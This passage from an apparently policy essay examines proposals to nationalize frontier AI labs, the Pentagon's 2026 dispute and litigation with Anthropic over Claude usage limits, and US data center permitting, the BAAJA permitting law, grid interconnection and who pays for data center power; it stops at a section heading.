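Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist not involved in the senator's bill, would go further if investors abandoned OpenAI and Anthropic. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories. Congress would oversee the research, and separate public bodies would run the data centers like electric or water utilities. The plan would limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public, whereas competing companies now repeat each other's expensive runs. The government would not bail out shareholders, and staff would earn civil service pay.

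Schneier and Sanders's proposal fits awkwardly with their own observation that a frontier model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. The lasting asset is the staff, but private labs pay far more than the civil service. If many researchers left for Google or Meta, the public would own two shrinking organizations and some aging models. Schneier and Sanders accept that people who want higher pay can leave, and reply that the founders always claimed to care more about their mission than about money.

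Their condition also hasn't been met. If Anthropic did fail, the government would have to decide how many of its huge computing commitments to take on. A bankruptcy court could cancel some of these contracts, at the expense of the chip and cloud companies that signed them.

Others want a single national project whether or not the market fails, usually modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a program for AI in November 2024. A single project appeals to people worried about safety mainly because American labs would stop racing each other, so the project's leaders could slow down without losing customers to a domestic rival.

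Comparing a national AI project to the Manhattan Project makes the government seem better able to afford one than it is. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, and Anthropic alone spends twice that in a year. The bomb also had a single customer and a test that everybody could see. No private nuclear industry existed in 1942, whereas a national AI project would have to take over companies that already serve businesses around the world, or compete with them for staff.

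Secrecy is another weakness. In July 1945 about 70 scientists in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. Officials kept it from reaching him in time. Researchers who object to a private lab's decisions can resign and join a rival, or tell the press, as several did in September 2026. Both would be difficult on a classified project. Secrecy also didn't stop Soviet spies at Los Alamos from passing on the bomb's design.

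China would probably respond to an American project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would see an attempt to monopolize superintelligence as a threat and might sabotage it. A single project could therefore intensify the race between countries while ending the one between American companies.

| Arrangement | What officials would control | What could restrain them |
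|---|---|---|
| Stake without votes | A share of profits | The company's board, which keeps control |
| Sanders's fund | Votes on directors and major decisions | Other shareholders, the Senate and courts |
| National laboratory | The research agenda, pay, prices and access | Congress, through laws and budgets |
| Single national project | The pace and aims of all American frontier work | A few cleared members of Congress |
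| Emergency powers | Whose orders a company fills, and when | The limits of the statute, and courts |

### Emergency powers

The government can give a company orders without owning shares in it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and to fill them before other work. A developer with too few chips to serve everyone could have to serve the military first.

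It is much less clear whether the act could force a developer to change its product. A steel company that receives a priority order supplies the steel it already makes, but requiring a developer to retrain a model to stop refusing certain tasks is closer to telling the company what to invent. Courts have not settled whether the act allows this.

Courts have limited the government's power to seize private companies. In 1952 Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without authorization from Congress. A president who tried to nationalize an AI lab by executive order would face that precedent, but procurement rules and national security law give the government less visible ways to put pressure on a lab.

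### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest recent example began in July 2025, when the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. US defense and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic had loosened its usual rules for these customers but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

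In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract permit "any lawful use". On February 24 he met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records two threats. Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, treating it as dangerous to national security, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The supply chain designation is meant for products that an adversary might sabotage.

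Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that defense contractors could not do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

The government has a reasonable argument that it, rather than a company, should make military decisions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon in court, said in a statement that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but they can't remove Amodei. A commander also needs to know that software will work during an operation. The Pentagon cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in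 a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

Anthropic replied that it was describing what its product could safely do. It thought Claude was too unreliable to choose human targets without supervision, and said that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and could not switch it off.

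Both sides accept that the Pentagon could have canceled the contract. It was worth up to $200 million, about one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, so the company could have borne the loss. A ban on dealing with any defense contractor was far more threatening, because many of the largest American companies do some military work. Officials who can cut a company off from those customers have power over it even if the government owns no shares in it and issues it no licences.

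### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and issued a final judgment for the company on August 27, six months after Trump's announcement. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. By then the Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Lin noted that the Pentagon had continued to negotiate a contract with Anthropic immediately after calling the company a threat. MeriTalk reported that her ruling left the department free to choose a different supplier by lawful means.

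The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On September 25 it upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the law to cover the risk that anyone, whatever their motive, might manipulate a product so that it stops doing its job. Anthropic had no switch to disable Claude, but it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon would need new versions. The majority also decided that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

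Both rulings can stand for now because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently. The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. But the two courts disagreed about why the government acted, even though they looked at much the same events.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that the words around "manipulate" in the 2018 law, such as "sabotage", show that Congress meant deceptive acts, and she said Anthropic had enforced its limits openly. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also argues that Congress wrote the law with different threats in mind.

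On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. Until a court decides otherwise, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work.

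The libertarian fear of coercive power looks well founded here. Officials used a security label against a company that had openly refused their terms. A judge blocked one version of the label within a month, but the other was still in force in November. A small developer might have given in or gone bankrupt. The reasoning in the September ruling could also apply to almost any AI supplier, since nearly all of them retrain their models and could introduce new refusals. Independent courts stopped part of the punishment, which is an argument for writing judicial review into any law that gives officials power over developers.

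Public ownership would have removed both the confrontation and the company's ability to refuse. If Claude had belonged to a national laboratory, the secretary could have asked its director to drop the two limits, and a director who owed the job to the president would have found it hard to refuse. Congress could settle the disagreement by deciding when the military may use AI to choose targets or watch Americans. A contract for "any lawful use" would then include Congress's limits, whether a private company or the government owned the model.

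## Permitting the power and the data centers

A public laboratory would need land, chips and a great deal of electricity, just as a private one does. To build a one-gigawatt campus in the United States, a developer needs approvals from a county, a state environmental agency and a utility, and sometimes from federal agencies as well. Some of these approvals can proceed at the same time. Approval times vary widely from place to place, so the table gives rough ranges.

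| Approval | Who decides | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | County or city | 6 to 18 months |
| Air permit | State or local air agency | A few months for backup generators, 12 to 18 months for a large gas plant |
| Wetlands permit | Army Corps of Engineers | 2 months under a general permit, often a year for an individual one |
| Grid connection | Utility, often with a regional grid operator | 1 to 3 years if the grid has room, up to 7 if it doesn't |
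| Power line | State utility commission, plus federal agencies on federal land | 1 to 2 years within one state, sometimes over 10 across several |
| Interstate gas pipeline | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | 1 to 2 years |

### Local and state approvals

Where zoning already allows data centers, the developer may need little more than a site plan and building permits. Otherwise, local officials have to rezone the land or grant a special permit after public hearings. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, stopped automatically allowing new ones in March 2025. Even if officials approve a project, a court can overturn their decision. In August 2025 a state judge voided the rezoning for a huge data center complex in neighboring Prince William County, about 20 months after the vote, because the county had not given proper notice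 of the hearing. Federal permitting reform doesn't affect such cases, which arise under state law.

Nearly every large data center has diesel generators for power cuts, and these need an air permit. State or local agencies issue most such permits under the federal Clean Air Act. A campus with its own large gas plant usually counts as a major source of pollution. The agency has a year to decide once the application is complete, and the developer can't start building the plant until it does. Some developers haven't waited for a permit. xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis data center for months without permits, arguing that the turbines were temporary. The county health department approved 15 of them in July 2025.

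The local water utility usually decides whether it can supply the cooling system. If construction would fill wetlands or streams, the developer also needs approval from the Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps has general permits that spare developers an individual review for common types of small projects.

### Connecting to the grid

Interconnection, the process of connecting to the grid, works differently for large users and power plants. A data center applies to its utility, which studies whether the existing lines and substations can carry the load. A one-gigawatt data center uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, so the utility often has to add capacity first. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, warned developers that a large new data center could wait up to seven years for a connection.

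Power plants wait in their own queue to connect to the grid. About 2,290 gigawatts of generation and storage were waiting at the end of 2024, nearly twice the combined capacity of all existing American power plants, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures in Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). The median project built between 2018 and 2024 took about 4.5 years from its connection request to operation. Developers abandon most of these projects, so the queue overstates how much power is coming. Many developers file several requests to find the cheapest location, and the grid operator must study each one.

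### When federal review applies

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they provide land, money or a permit. Most data centers are built on private land with private money. *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that NEPA doesn't apply to such a project if it needs only state and local approvals. The law therefore matters less for the data center itself than for the power line, pipeline or power plant that serves it.

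Routine types of project qualify for a categorical exclusion and need no study. If an agency doesn't know whether a project's effects will be significant, it writes an environmental assessment. If it expects significant effects, it must write an environmental impact statement, which is much longer and compares alternatives. The agency doesn't have to choose the least harmful option. More than 100,000 federal actions a year are subject to NEPA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), but fewer than one in a hundred needs an impact statement.

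The White House puts the average permitting review for an energy project at 4.5 years, which was also the average for environmental impact statements that agencies finished between 2010 and 2018. Reviews have since become faster. Camacho, Glicksman, Andreen and colleagues (2026), legal scholars who wrote to House leaders against the new permitting law, cite a median of 2.2 years for impact statements finished in 2024, 28 percent less than in 2020. Part of the gap between 4.5 and 2.2 years arises because a few very slow reviews raise an average more than a median. In 2023 Congress also set deadlines of two years for an impact statement and one year for an environmental assessment, as the Council on Environmental Quality's *NEPA Deadlines and Timelines Reports* explain.

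The evidence on lawsuits is less consistent. Among projects that completed a full impact statement, Resources for the Future found in July 2025 that opponents had sued over nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson of Stanford had earlier found lawsuits over almost two-thirds of solar projects and 31 percent of transmission lines. These samples are small, so a few cases can greatly change the percentages.

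In the Resources for the Future study, projects that faced a lawsuit took 53 months to reach operation, and the others took 38. Opponents are more likely to sue over large and unpopular projects, which might have been slower anyway, so lawsuits may not explain the whole 15-month difference. The Breakthrough Institute reviewed 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71 percent of the cases about energy projects, and Joule Post gives the average delay as 3.9 years. Developers can often build while a case continues, so that figure is better understood as the length of the dispute. It also leaves out cases that ended before reaching an appeals court.

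The risk of a lawsuit can hurt even projects that are never sued. A developer can't predict whether someone will sue or a judge will stop construction. *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop*, from the Institute for Progress, argues that this uncertainty makes borrowing more expensive and discourages marginal projects.

### Seven County and the July 2025 order

The Supreme Court had already made NEPA lawsuits harder to win. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, opponents challenged an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of northeastern Utah. A federal board had written a 3,600-page impact statement, but an appeals court canceled the board's approval of the railway, partly because the board had said too little about the oil wells the railway would encourage and the refineries it would supply. On May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court reversed that decision without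 dissent. It ruled that the board did not have to study separate projects at either end of the line, and that judges owe agencies "substantial deference" on how broad and detailed a review should be.

An agency reviewing a power line could now reasonably leave out the environmental effects of the data center the line would supply. *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review* (Waters, 2026) reports that FERC has since changed one of its own requirements for environmental analysis, citing the ruling.

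On July 23, 2025, the day he published his AI Action Plan, Trump signed an order on data center permits. It covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with their power lines, pipelines and power plants. Agencies had to look for categorical exclusions that could apply to these projects and offer suitable federal land. They also had to presume that the National Environmental Policy Act does not apply if federal money covers less than half of a project's cost. A $2 billion project with a $900 million federal grant could therefore avoid an environmental review under the act. But an order can't shorten a county's hearings or a utility's study, and a court can still decide that an agency applied the wrong exclusion.

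When the Interior Department first approved a data center on federal land, in Nevada, it relied on a review of a solar power plant. An appeals board within the department suspended the approval because environmental groups were likely to show that relying on that review violated NEPA, according to Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada*. Using the earlier review saved the time a new study would have taken, but the developer could not use the suspended approval.

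### What BAAJA changes in court

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) goes much further. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced it on September 30, 2026. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, the House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, and Trump signed it two days later. Its changes to NEPA lawsuits took effect immediately.

| | Before | Under BAAJA |
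|---|---|---|
| **Time to sue** | Usually six years | 150 days |
| **Where to sue** | Usually a district court | The appeals court for the project's region |
| **Who may sue** | Anyone the decision harms, on any issue that someone raised in comments | Only people who commented, on issues they raised themselves, if they suffer "direct harm" |
| **If the review is flawed** | A judge could cancel the approval | The approval stands while the agency corrects the review |
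| **Stopping work during the case** | Possible | Not for a NEPA violation alone |

Reports differ on the old time limit for lawsuits because it depended on the type of project. NEPA set no limit, so the general six-year limit for suing the federal government applied. Large projects in a federal tracking program called FAST-41 had a two-year limit, and highway projects already had a 150-day limit. Opponents of a gas pipeline approved by FERC had only 60 days after the commission's final order. The limit therefore fell from six years to 150 days for a power line across federal land outside the FAST-41 program, but many other developers already faced limits shorter than six years.

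The shorter limit may also matter less than it seems. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, Bookbinder (2026) strongly opposes the law but concedes that 150 days is more than enough for anyone who followed the review. Opponents already try to sue quickly, before construction makes their case pointless. The change will do more harm to people who hear about a project late. Joule Post reports that the limit applies to every lawsuit filed since the signing. If the law has no grace period, anyone who still planned to challenge an approval from June 2026 lost the right on December 3.

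The rule on who may sue could cause odd results. Suppose a farmer comments on the noise from a proposed power line, and a conservation group comments on its danger to cranes. If the agency's answer about the cranes is badly wrong and the group can't afford a lawyer, the farmer can't raise the issue in court because the farmer commented only on the noise. Bookbinder calls a similar rule in energy law an "enormously problematic" trap. The requirement to have commented doesn't apply to projects whose comment period came before the law.

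The largest change is that courts lose the power to cancel an approval. An agency that loses in court has to do more work on its review, while the developer keeps building. Bookbinder thinks this gives agencies a reason to put very little effort into reviews. He also admits that judges had become reluctant to cancel approvals, since an agency usually reaches the same decision after correcting its study. Even the Institute for Progress, which supports BAAJA, saw "downsides" in the same approach when an earlier House bill proposed it. A court could still stop a project under another law, such as the Clean Water Act, but BAAJA makes that harder too.

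Sending cases straight to an appeals court removes one round of litigation, but lawyers quoted in Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* caution that this may not produce faster results.

BAAJA also reduces the number of reviews. An agency can combine several categorical exclusions to cover one project, or accept an equivalent state or tribal review instead of doing its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). New exclusions cover replacing the wires on existing power lines and upgrading existing gas pipelines. In *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026), the free-market R Street Institute considers these exclusions appropriate. The case for the power line exclusion is strong because new wires can carry much more power on the same towers.

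### Permits that agencies cannot take back

In August 2025 the Interior Department ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm that was about 80 percent complete and had all its federal permits. A judge let construction resume a month later. Cases like this persuaded many Democrats that developers needed protection from presidents as well as lawsuits.

BAAJA's "project certainty" title bars federal agencies from revoking, suspending or materially changing a permit, with some exceptions. The version introduced in September would have protected permits in effect on September 16, 2026. A November substitute changed the date to November 6 (Bookbinder 2026, *The Managers’ Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*). An agency that breaks the rule could owe the developer a large sum. Camacho and colleagues also object to a provision that would let developers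 recover 50 to 100 percent of construction costs if they show a substantial rise in denials for their type of project.

The protection applies to a gas plant or a data center with a federal permit as much as to a wind farm. Earthjustice's *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) notes that none of the exceptions covers a permit that an earlier administration issued illegally. Suppose the Corps lets a data center campus fill a wetland, and a court later finds that the Corps ignored the risk of floods downstream. The Corps would have to correct its study, but Bookbinder thinks the protection would then stop it from changing the permit, so the correction would have no practical effect.

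This part of the law could also affect cases like the one in Nevada, because an appeals board inside the Interior Department may no longer be able to suspend a data center's approval if the board counts as part of a federal agency. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump signs Mike Lee’s bill that could make it harder to stop* (2026) reports the same concern about data centers on public land in Utah. Courts will probably have to decide how far the protection reaches.

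The Institute for Progress's *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) defends the rule as a limit on political abuse, which it regards as a threat to every kind of infrastructure. But the law as written protects good and bad decisions alike. Congress could have protected Revolution Wind with a narrower rule that banned agencies from revoking a permit without new evidence of serious harm, but still let them revoke one they had issued illegally.

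### Building power lines

Supporters and opponents of the bill agree most about transmission. Earthjustice urged Congress to reject the bill but praises its grid reforms as transformative. In *263. Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA* (2026), law professor Steve Vladeck wants Congress to wait but considers the same reforms overdue.

Most power lines need approval from every state they cross. A state has little reason to approve a line that crosses it to serve customers elsewhere, so long lines face the veto problem Bagley described. The developers of SunZia, a 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, applied to cross federal land in 2008 and started construction in 2023. NEPA caused only part of the delay, because the military also objected to the route near a missile range.

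Camacho and colleagues argue that transmission reform was not worth the law's other effects, since FERC can already approve a line if a state refuses or delays. But this power applies only inside corridors designated by the Energy Department, and courts struck down the department's first attempt to designate them. By 2025 FERC had never used the power to get a line built, so its existence is weak evidence that the old law was adequate.

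The transmission title of the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026; substitute text from early November) covers permits for new lines, planning, and faster interconnection for power plants. It also bans rights of first refusal, which let the existing local utility claim a new line before competitors can bid. More bidders should lower the cost, as the highway research suggests. Other sections cover what data centers should pay for the grid.

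The transmission reforms are unlikely to help a campus that needs power before 2030. FERC first has to turn the transmission title into detailed rules, and it has more to do than any other agency, according to Heatmap's *BAAJA Is Now Law. Here’s What Happens Next* (2026). Companies can then challenge those rules in court, and even an approved line takes years to build.

Rhodium Group's modeling, which the sponsors relied on, projects power-sector emissions about 3 percent lower in 2040 in its middle case, according to Bookbinder. He objects that the modeling leaves out the effects of the permit protections. People who support the law mainly for the climate are therefore accepting weaker environmental enforcement now in return for a fairly small and uncertain reduction in emissions later.

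### Deadlines and the staff to meet them

Federal agencies have until June 1, 2027, 180 days after the signing, to revise their NEPA procedures, which many only recently rewrote. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, had maintained government-wide rules for decades but rescinded them in April 2025, leaving each agency to write its own. *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules* (Guillén, 2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency was still proposing changes to its procedures in June 2026. The agency now has to review them again.

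The council must also publish standards for permitting data by early February, and agencies need basic digital permitting tools by June. *BAAJA implementation* (Johansson 2026) describes what these tools should do, such as screen projects automatically and analyze public comments. AI could plausibly do much of that work. Heatmap expects the full set of new rules to take about two years.

Deadlines apply to nearly every stage of a review, and agencies have one year to decide on complete applications that need neither an assessment nor an impact statement. If a review is late, the senior career officials responsible must spend at least half their workweek on it, and the head of the agency may not travel more than 25 miles on official business until it is finished. Bookbinder doubts that these penalties are constitutional.

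They could also slow other projects. An official who divides her week equally among ten reviews gives each a tenth of it. If one runs late and takes half her week, each of the other nine gets an eighteenth, a cut of about 44 percent, and some of those may then run late too.

The Federation of American Scientists reports that the law excuses missed deadlines only for events such as natural disasters, national emergencies and long government shutdowns, so a shortage of staff or money doesn't count. Yet Heatmap describes the law as having almost no funding. It gives agencies more to do in less time and punishes them if they fail, which is nearly the opposite of what Liscow and colleagues' highway research would support.

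There is little evidence yet on how well the 2023 deadlines work. By June 2025 the Forest Service had reported missing 22 deadlines for assessments and none for impact statements, according to the Council on Environmental Quality. The absence of missed deadlines for impact statements isn't very informative, because the two-year limit was only just beginning to expire for reviews that started under the new law. In 2022 Congress had also given agencies about $1 billion for environmental reviews, so extra staff as well as deadlines could explain why reviews were shorter in 2024.

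An understaffed agency has two easy ways to meet a deadline. It can keep telling developers their applications are incomplete, so the clock never starts, or it can write a thin review, knowing a court can't cancel the approval. Official completion times would look excellent in both cases. Better measures would include the time from a developer's first application to a final decision, and how often courts send reviews back.

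### A timeline for a one-gigawatt campus

A campus can open only when both its buildings and its power are ready. The following example starts when the developer applies for zoning and a grid connection on the same day. The times are assumptions within the ranges given earlier:

- Zoning takes 12 months, other permits run alongside it, and construction takes 24 months. The buildings are ready in month 36.
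- The utility needs 12 months to study the connection and then decides that the campus requires a new power line, which takes 24 months to build.
- State approval of the line takes 18 months. If the line crosses federal land, an impact statement takes 26 months, the 2024 median.
- A lawsuit adds 15 months before BAAJA and none afterwards.
- Under BAAJA, the agency meets the two-year deadline for impact statements.
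- If the developer builds a gas plant instead, turbines arrive 48 months after the order and take 9 months to install. The air permit and the pipeline are ready before then.

| Power supply | Full power before BAAJA | Full power under BAAJA | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New line on private land | Month 54 | Month 54 | 0 |
| New line across federal land | Month 62 | Month 60 | 2 |
| The same line, with a lawsuit | Month 77 | Month 60 | 17 |
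| Gas plant on site | Month 57 | Month 57 | 0 |

In every row, full power arrives after the buildings are ready. The gap is 18 to 26 months without a lawsuit and 41 months with one under the old rules. A zoning delay of a year would therefore not postpone full operation in any of these cases, though a county can still stop the project by refusing it outright.

BAAJA makes a large difference only in the third row. If opponents sue over 31 percent of lines that need an impact statement, the rate Bennon and Wilson found, the law would save an average of just under seven months for a line across federal land. This estimate favors the law because it assumes that agencies meet their deadlines and that no lawsuit under another statute stops the work. Shortening the utility's study from 12 months to 6 would save nearly as much time and would also help lines on private land.

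The developer of the gas plant is waiting for turbines. By late 2025, manufacturers of large turbines had orders stretching to the end of the decade, and permit reform can't change that. Faster approval would let the developer finish the pipeline earlier, but it wouldn't get the turbines delivered any sooner.

Developers can get some power sooner if they agree to use less when the grid is under strain. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that existing American power plants could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent, the equivalent of about 22 hours at full load. The study did not check whether local lines could carry the power, so a data center in northern Virginia might still have to wait. But where the lines have spare capacity, a contract to cut use at those times and some batteries could save more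 time than BAAJA does.

### China's faster pace

American officials often cite China as the reason to hurry. China added about 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to its National Energy Administration, and the United States added about 53. The tenfold difference overstates the gap in usable power, because most of the new Chinese capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum. China's electricity consumption rose by about 500 terawatt-hours that year, enough to run 57 one-gigawatt data center campuses around the clock. American consumption rose by roughly 100 terawatt-hours, enough to run 11.

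China also builds long power lines quickly. Its crews took about two years to build a 1,400-mile line from Hami, in the far west, to Chongqing. SunZia took about as long to build and is less than half the length, but most of the difference between the two projects is the 15 years SunZia's developers spent getting ready to build. In China, state-owned companies run almost the entire grid and plan lines before the customers arrive. Residents along the route have little power to object, and judges rarely stop a national project. BAAJA moves the United States a little in that direction by weakening the courts.

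A government can plan power lines in advance without having weak courts. In 2008 Texas regulators chose windy areas of the state and ordered lines to them before most of the wind farms existed. Companies finished about 3,600 miles of line by early 2014 for roughly $7 billion. The project had advantages that a multistate line lacks, because the land was mostly private and one state commission made the decisions. Texas electricity customers paid for the lines, and would have had to pay even if the wind farms had never been built.

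## Setting who pays and what developers owe in return

Like Texas customers, an ordinary utility's customers can end up paying for lines that a data center never uses, because state regulators normally let the utility recover its reasonable costs from everyone it serves.

### How a data center changes other people's bills

A utility adds up its yearly costs, including a return for investors on the money it has put into equipment. Regulators divide the total among classes of customers, such as households and factories, and set rates to collect each class's share. Suppose a power line costs $1 billion and lasts 40 years, and regulators allow a return of 7.5 percent. In the first year customers owe $25 million toward the cost of the line and $75 million for the return, plus taxes and maintenance. A utility that builds more earns more, which gives it a reason to accept optimistic forecasts of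 demand.

Regulators try to make each customer pay the costs of serving that customer, a principle called cost causation. This principle works well for a substation that only one data center uses. *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026) reports that the costs of regional upgrades are much harder to assign, because the upgrades serve many customers across several jurisdictions.

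A small example shows how much the method matters. Suppose a million households share a grid with fixed costs of $600 million a year, so each pays $50 a month. Their combined demand peaks at two gigawatts. A developer then asks to connect a one-gigawatt data center, which requires new lines. The table shows each household's monthly payment if those lines add $150 million or $450 million a year to the grid's costs.

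| | Lines add $150 million | Lines add $450 million |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays in proportion to peak demand | $41.67 | $58.33 |
| Data center pays only the added cost | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| Data center pays the added cost and a third of the old grid | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Data center cancels, with no contract | $62.50 | $87.50 |
| Data center cancels, but owes 85 percent of the added cost | $51.88 | $55.63 |

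When the new lines are cheap, dividing costs by peak demand lowers household bills because the data center helps pay for existing equipment. Charging the data center only for the costs it adds would remove that saving. Dividing costs by peak demand raises household bills when the new lines are expensive. The two methods give the same result when the new lines cost $300 million a year, which is what the existing grid costs per gigawatt of peak demand.

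Cancellation is worse for households than either method of sharing, unless the developer has signed a contract to pay anyway. The contract's length also matters, because if a data center leaves after 12 years, the remaining customers still have to pay off 70 percent of the original cost of a 40-year line.

### What data centers have done to prices

The example leaves out the price of power itself, where the largest measured effect has appeared. PJM, which runs the grid in Washington, D.C., and 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in future years. Its independent market monitor recalculated the results of three auctions, held between July 2024 and December 2025, without existing and forecast data centers. It concluded that data centers accounted for $23.1 billion of the auctions' $47.2 billion total.

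That is $7.7 billion a year, or roughly one cent per kilowatt-hour that PJM's customers use. A home using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9 more. Some of the data centers in the forecast may never open, but customers pay the higher auction price anyway.

By contrast, a 2025 study by Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that states where electricity use grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. An additional 10 percent of growth was associated with prices about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, probably because utilities could spread the grid's fixed costs over more sales.

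The two results are compatible, because demand growth can lower bills while a grid has spare capacity and raise them once supply is tight. The higher PJM auction prices reached customers only in June 2025, after the period Wiser and colleagues studied. Their study also covers demand growth of every kind, and companies may choose states where power is already cheap.

Virginia's legislative auditor found in 2024 that existing rates divided costs fairly between data centers and other customers. Household bills can still rise under a fair division if total costs grow fast enough. The auditor projected that unconstrained growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040, after inflation.

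Power lines have so far cost customers less than the auctions have. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted $4.3 billion of projects in seven PJM states in 2024 that connected data centers at other customers' expense. At the first-year charge in the earlier example, these projects would cost customers about $430 million a year, compared with $7.7 billion for the auctions. But customers pay for lines over decades, and the cost accumulates as utilities build more.

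Severin Borenstein, an economist at Berkeley, explains in the Energy Institute Blog's *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (2026) that even if data centers pay for their own power, as is usually promised, their added demand still raises the price for everyone else. He also questions whether government should prevent such increases. Nobody asks gas exporters to compensate American households when exports raise the price of gas, and the higher price mostly transfers money from buyers to sellers. High prices are supposed to attract new power plants, but when those plants wait years to connect to the grid, customers can pay the high price for a long time before they get more supply.

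### Contracts and promises

States have relied mainly on special tariffs, which are published rates and terms for very large users. Since July 2025, AEP Ohio has required new data centers above 25 megawatts to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests to connect then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. The developers who dropped out were probably those least sure of building, so the tariff also gave the utility a better forecast of demand.

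The number of such tariffs has risen sharply since early 2025 (Martucci, 2026, *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*). Upfront payments and exit fees protect other customers if a data center cancels. A ramp schedule sets how quickly the data center may increase its electricity use, so the utility doesn't have to build for full demand on the first day. Utilities say these terms will keep ratepayers from paying for AI (Heatmap News, *Who Will Pay for Data Centers’ Energy?*). Some utilities instead negotiate individual contracts and keep the terms secret, which makes the claim hard to check.

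The White House has relied on a promise from companies, the March 2026 *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, in which President Trump called on leading AI companies to build, bring or buy all the energy their data centers need. The law firm Perkins Coie lists five commitments, including adding generating capacity and paying the full cost of grid upgrades. Adding capacity addresses Borenstein's objection better than paying a bill does, provided the new plants run when supply is tight. Trump had said a week before the signing that the deal would be mandatory, but E&E News' *What to know about Trump’s AI deal* reports that it has no enforcement mechanism beyond the pledge itself.

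In January 2026, the White House and the mid-Atlantic governors made a stronger proposal, urging PJM to hold a special auction for more than $15 billion of new power plants, with prices guaranteed for 15 years. CSIS's *Exploring the New Math Puzzle of a PJM Intervention* explains that new data centers would pay the entire cost. The existing price cap would continue for two more auctions, which protects customers in the short run but weakens the incentive to keep old plants open.

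### The federal energy regulator and BAAJA

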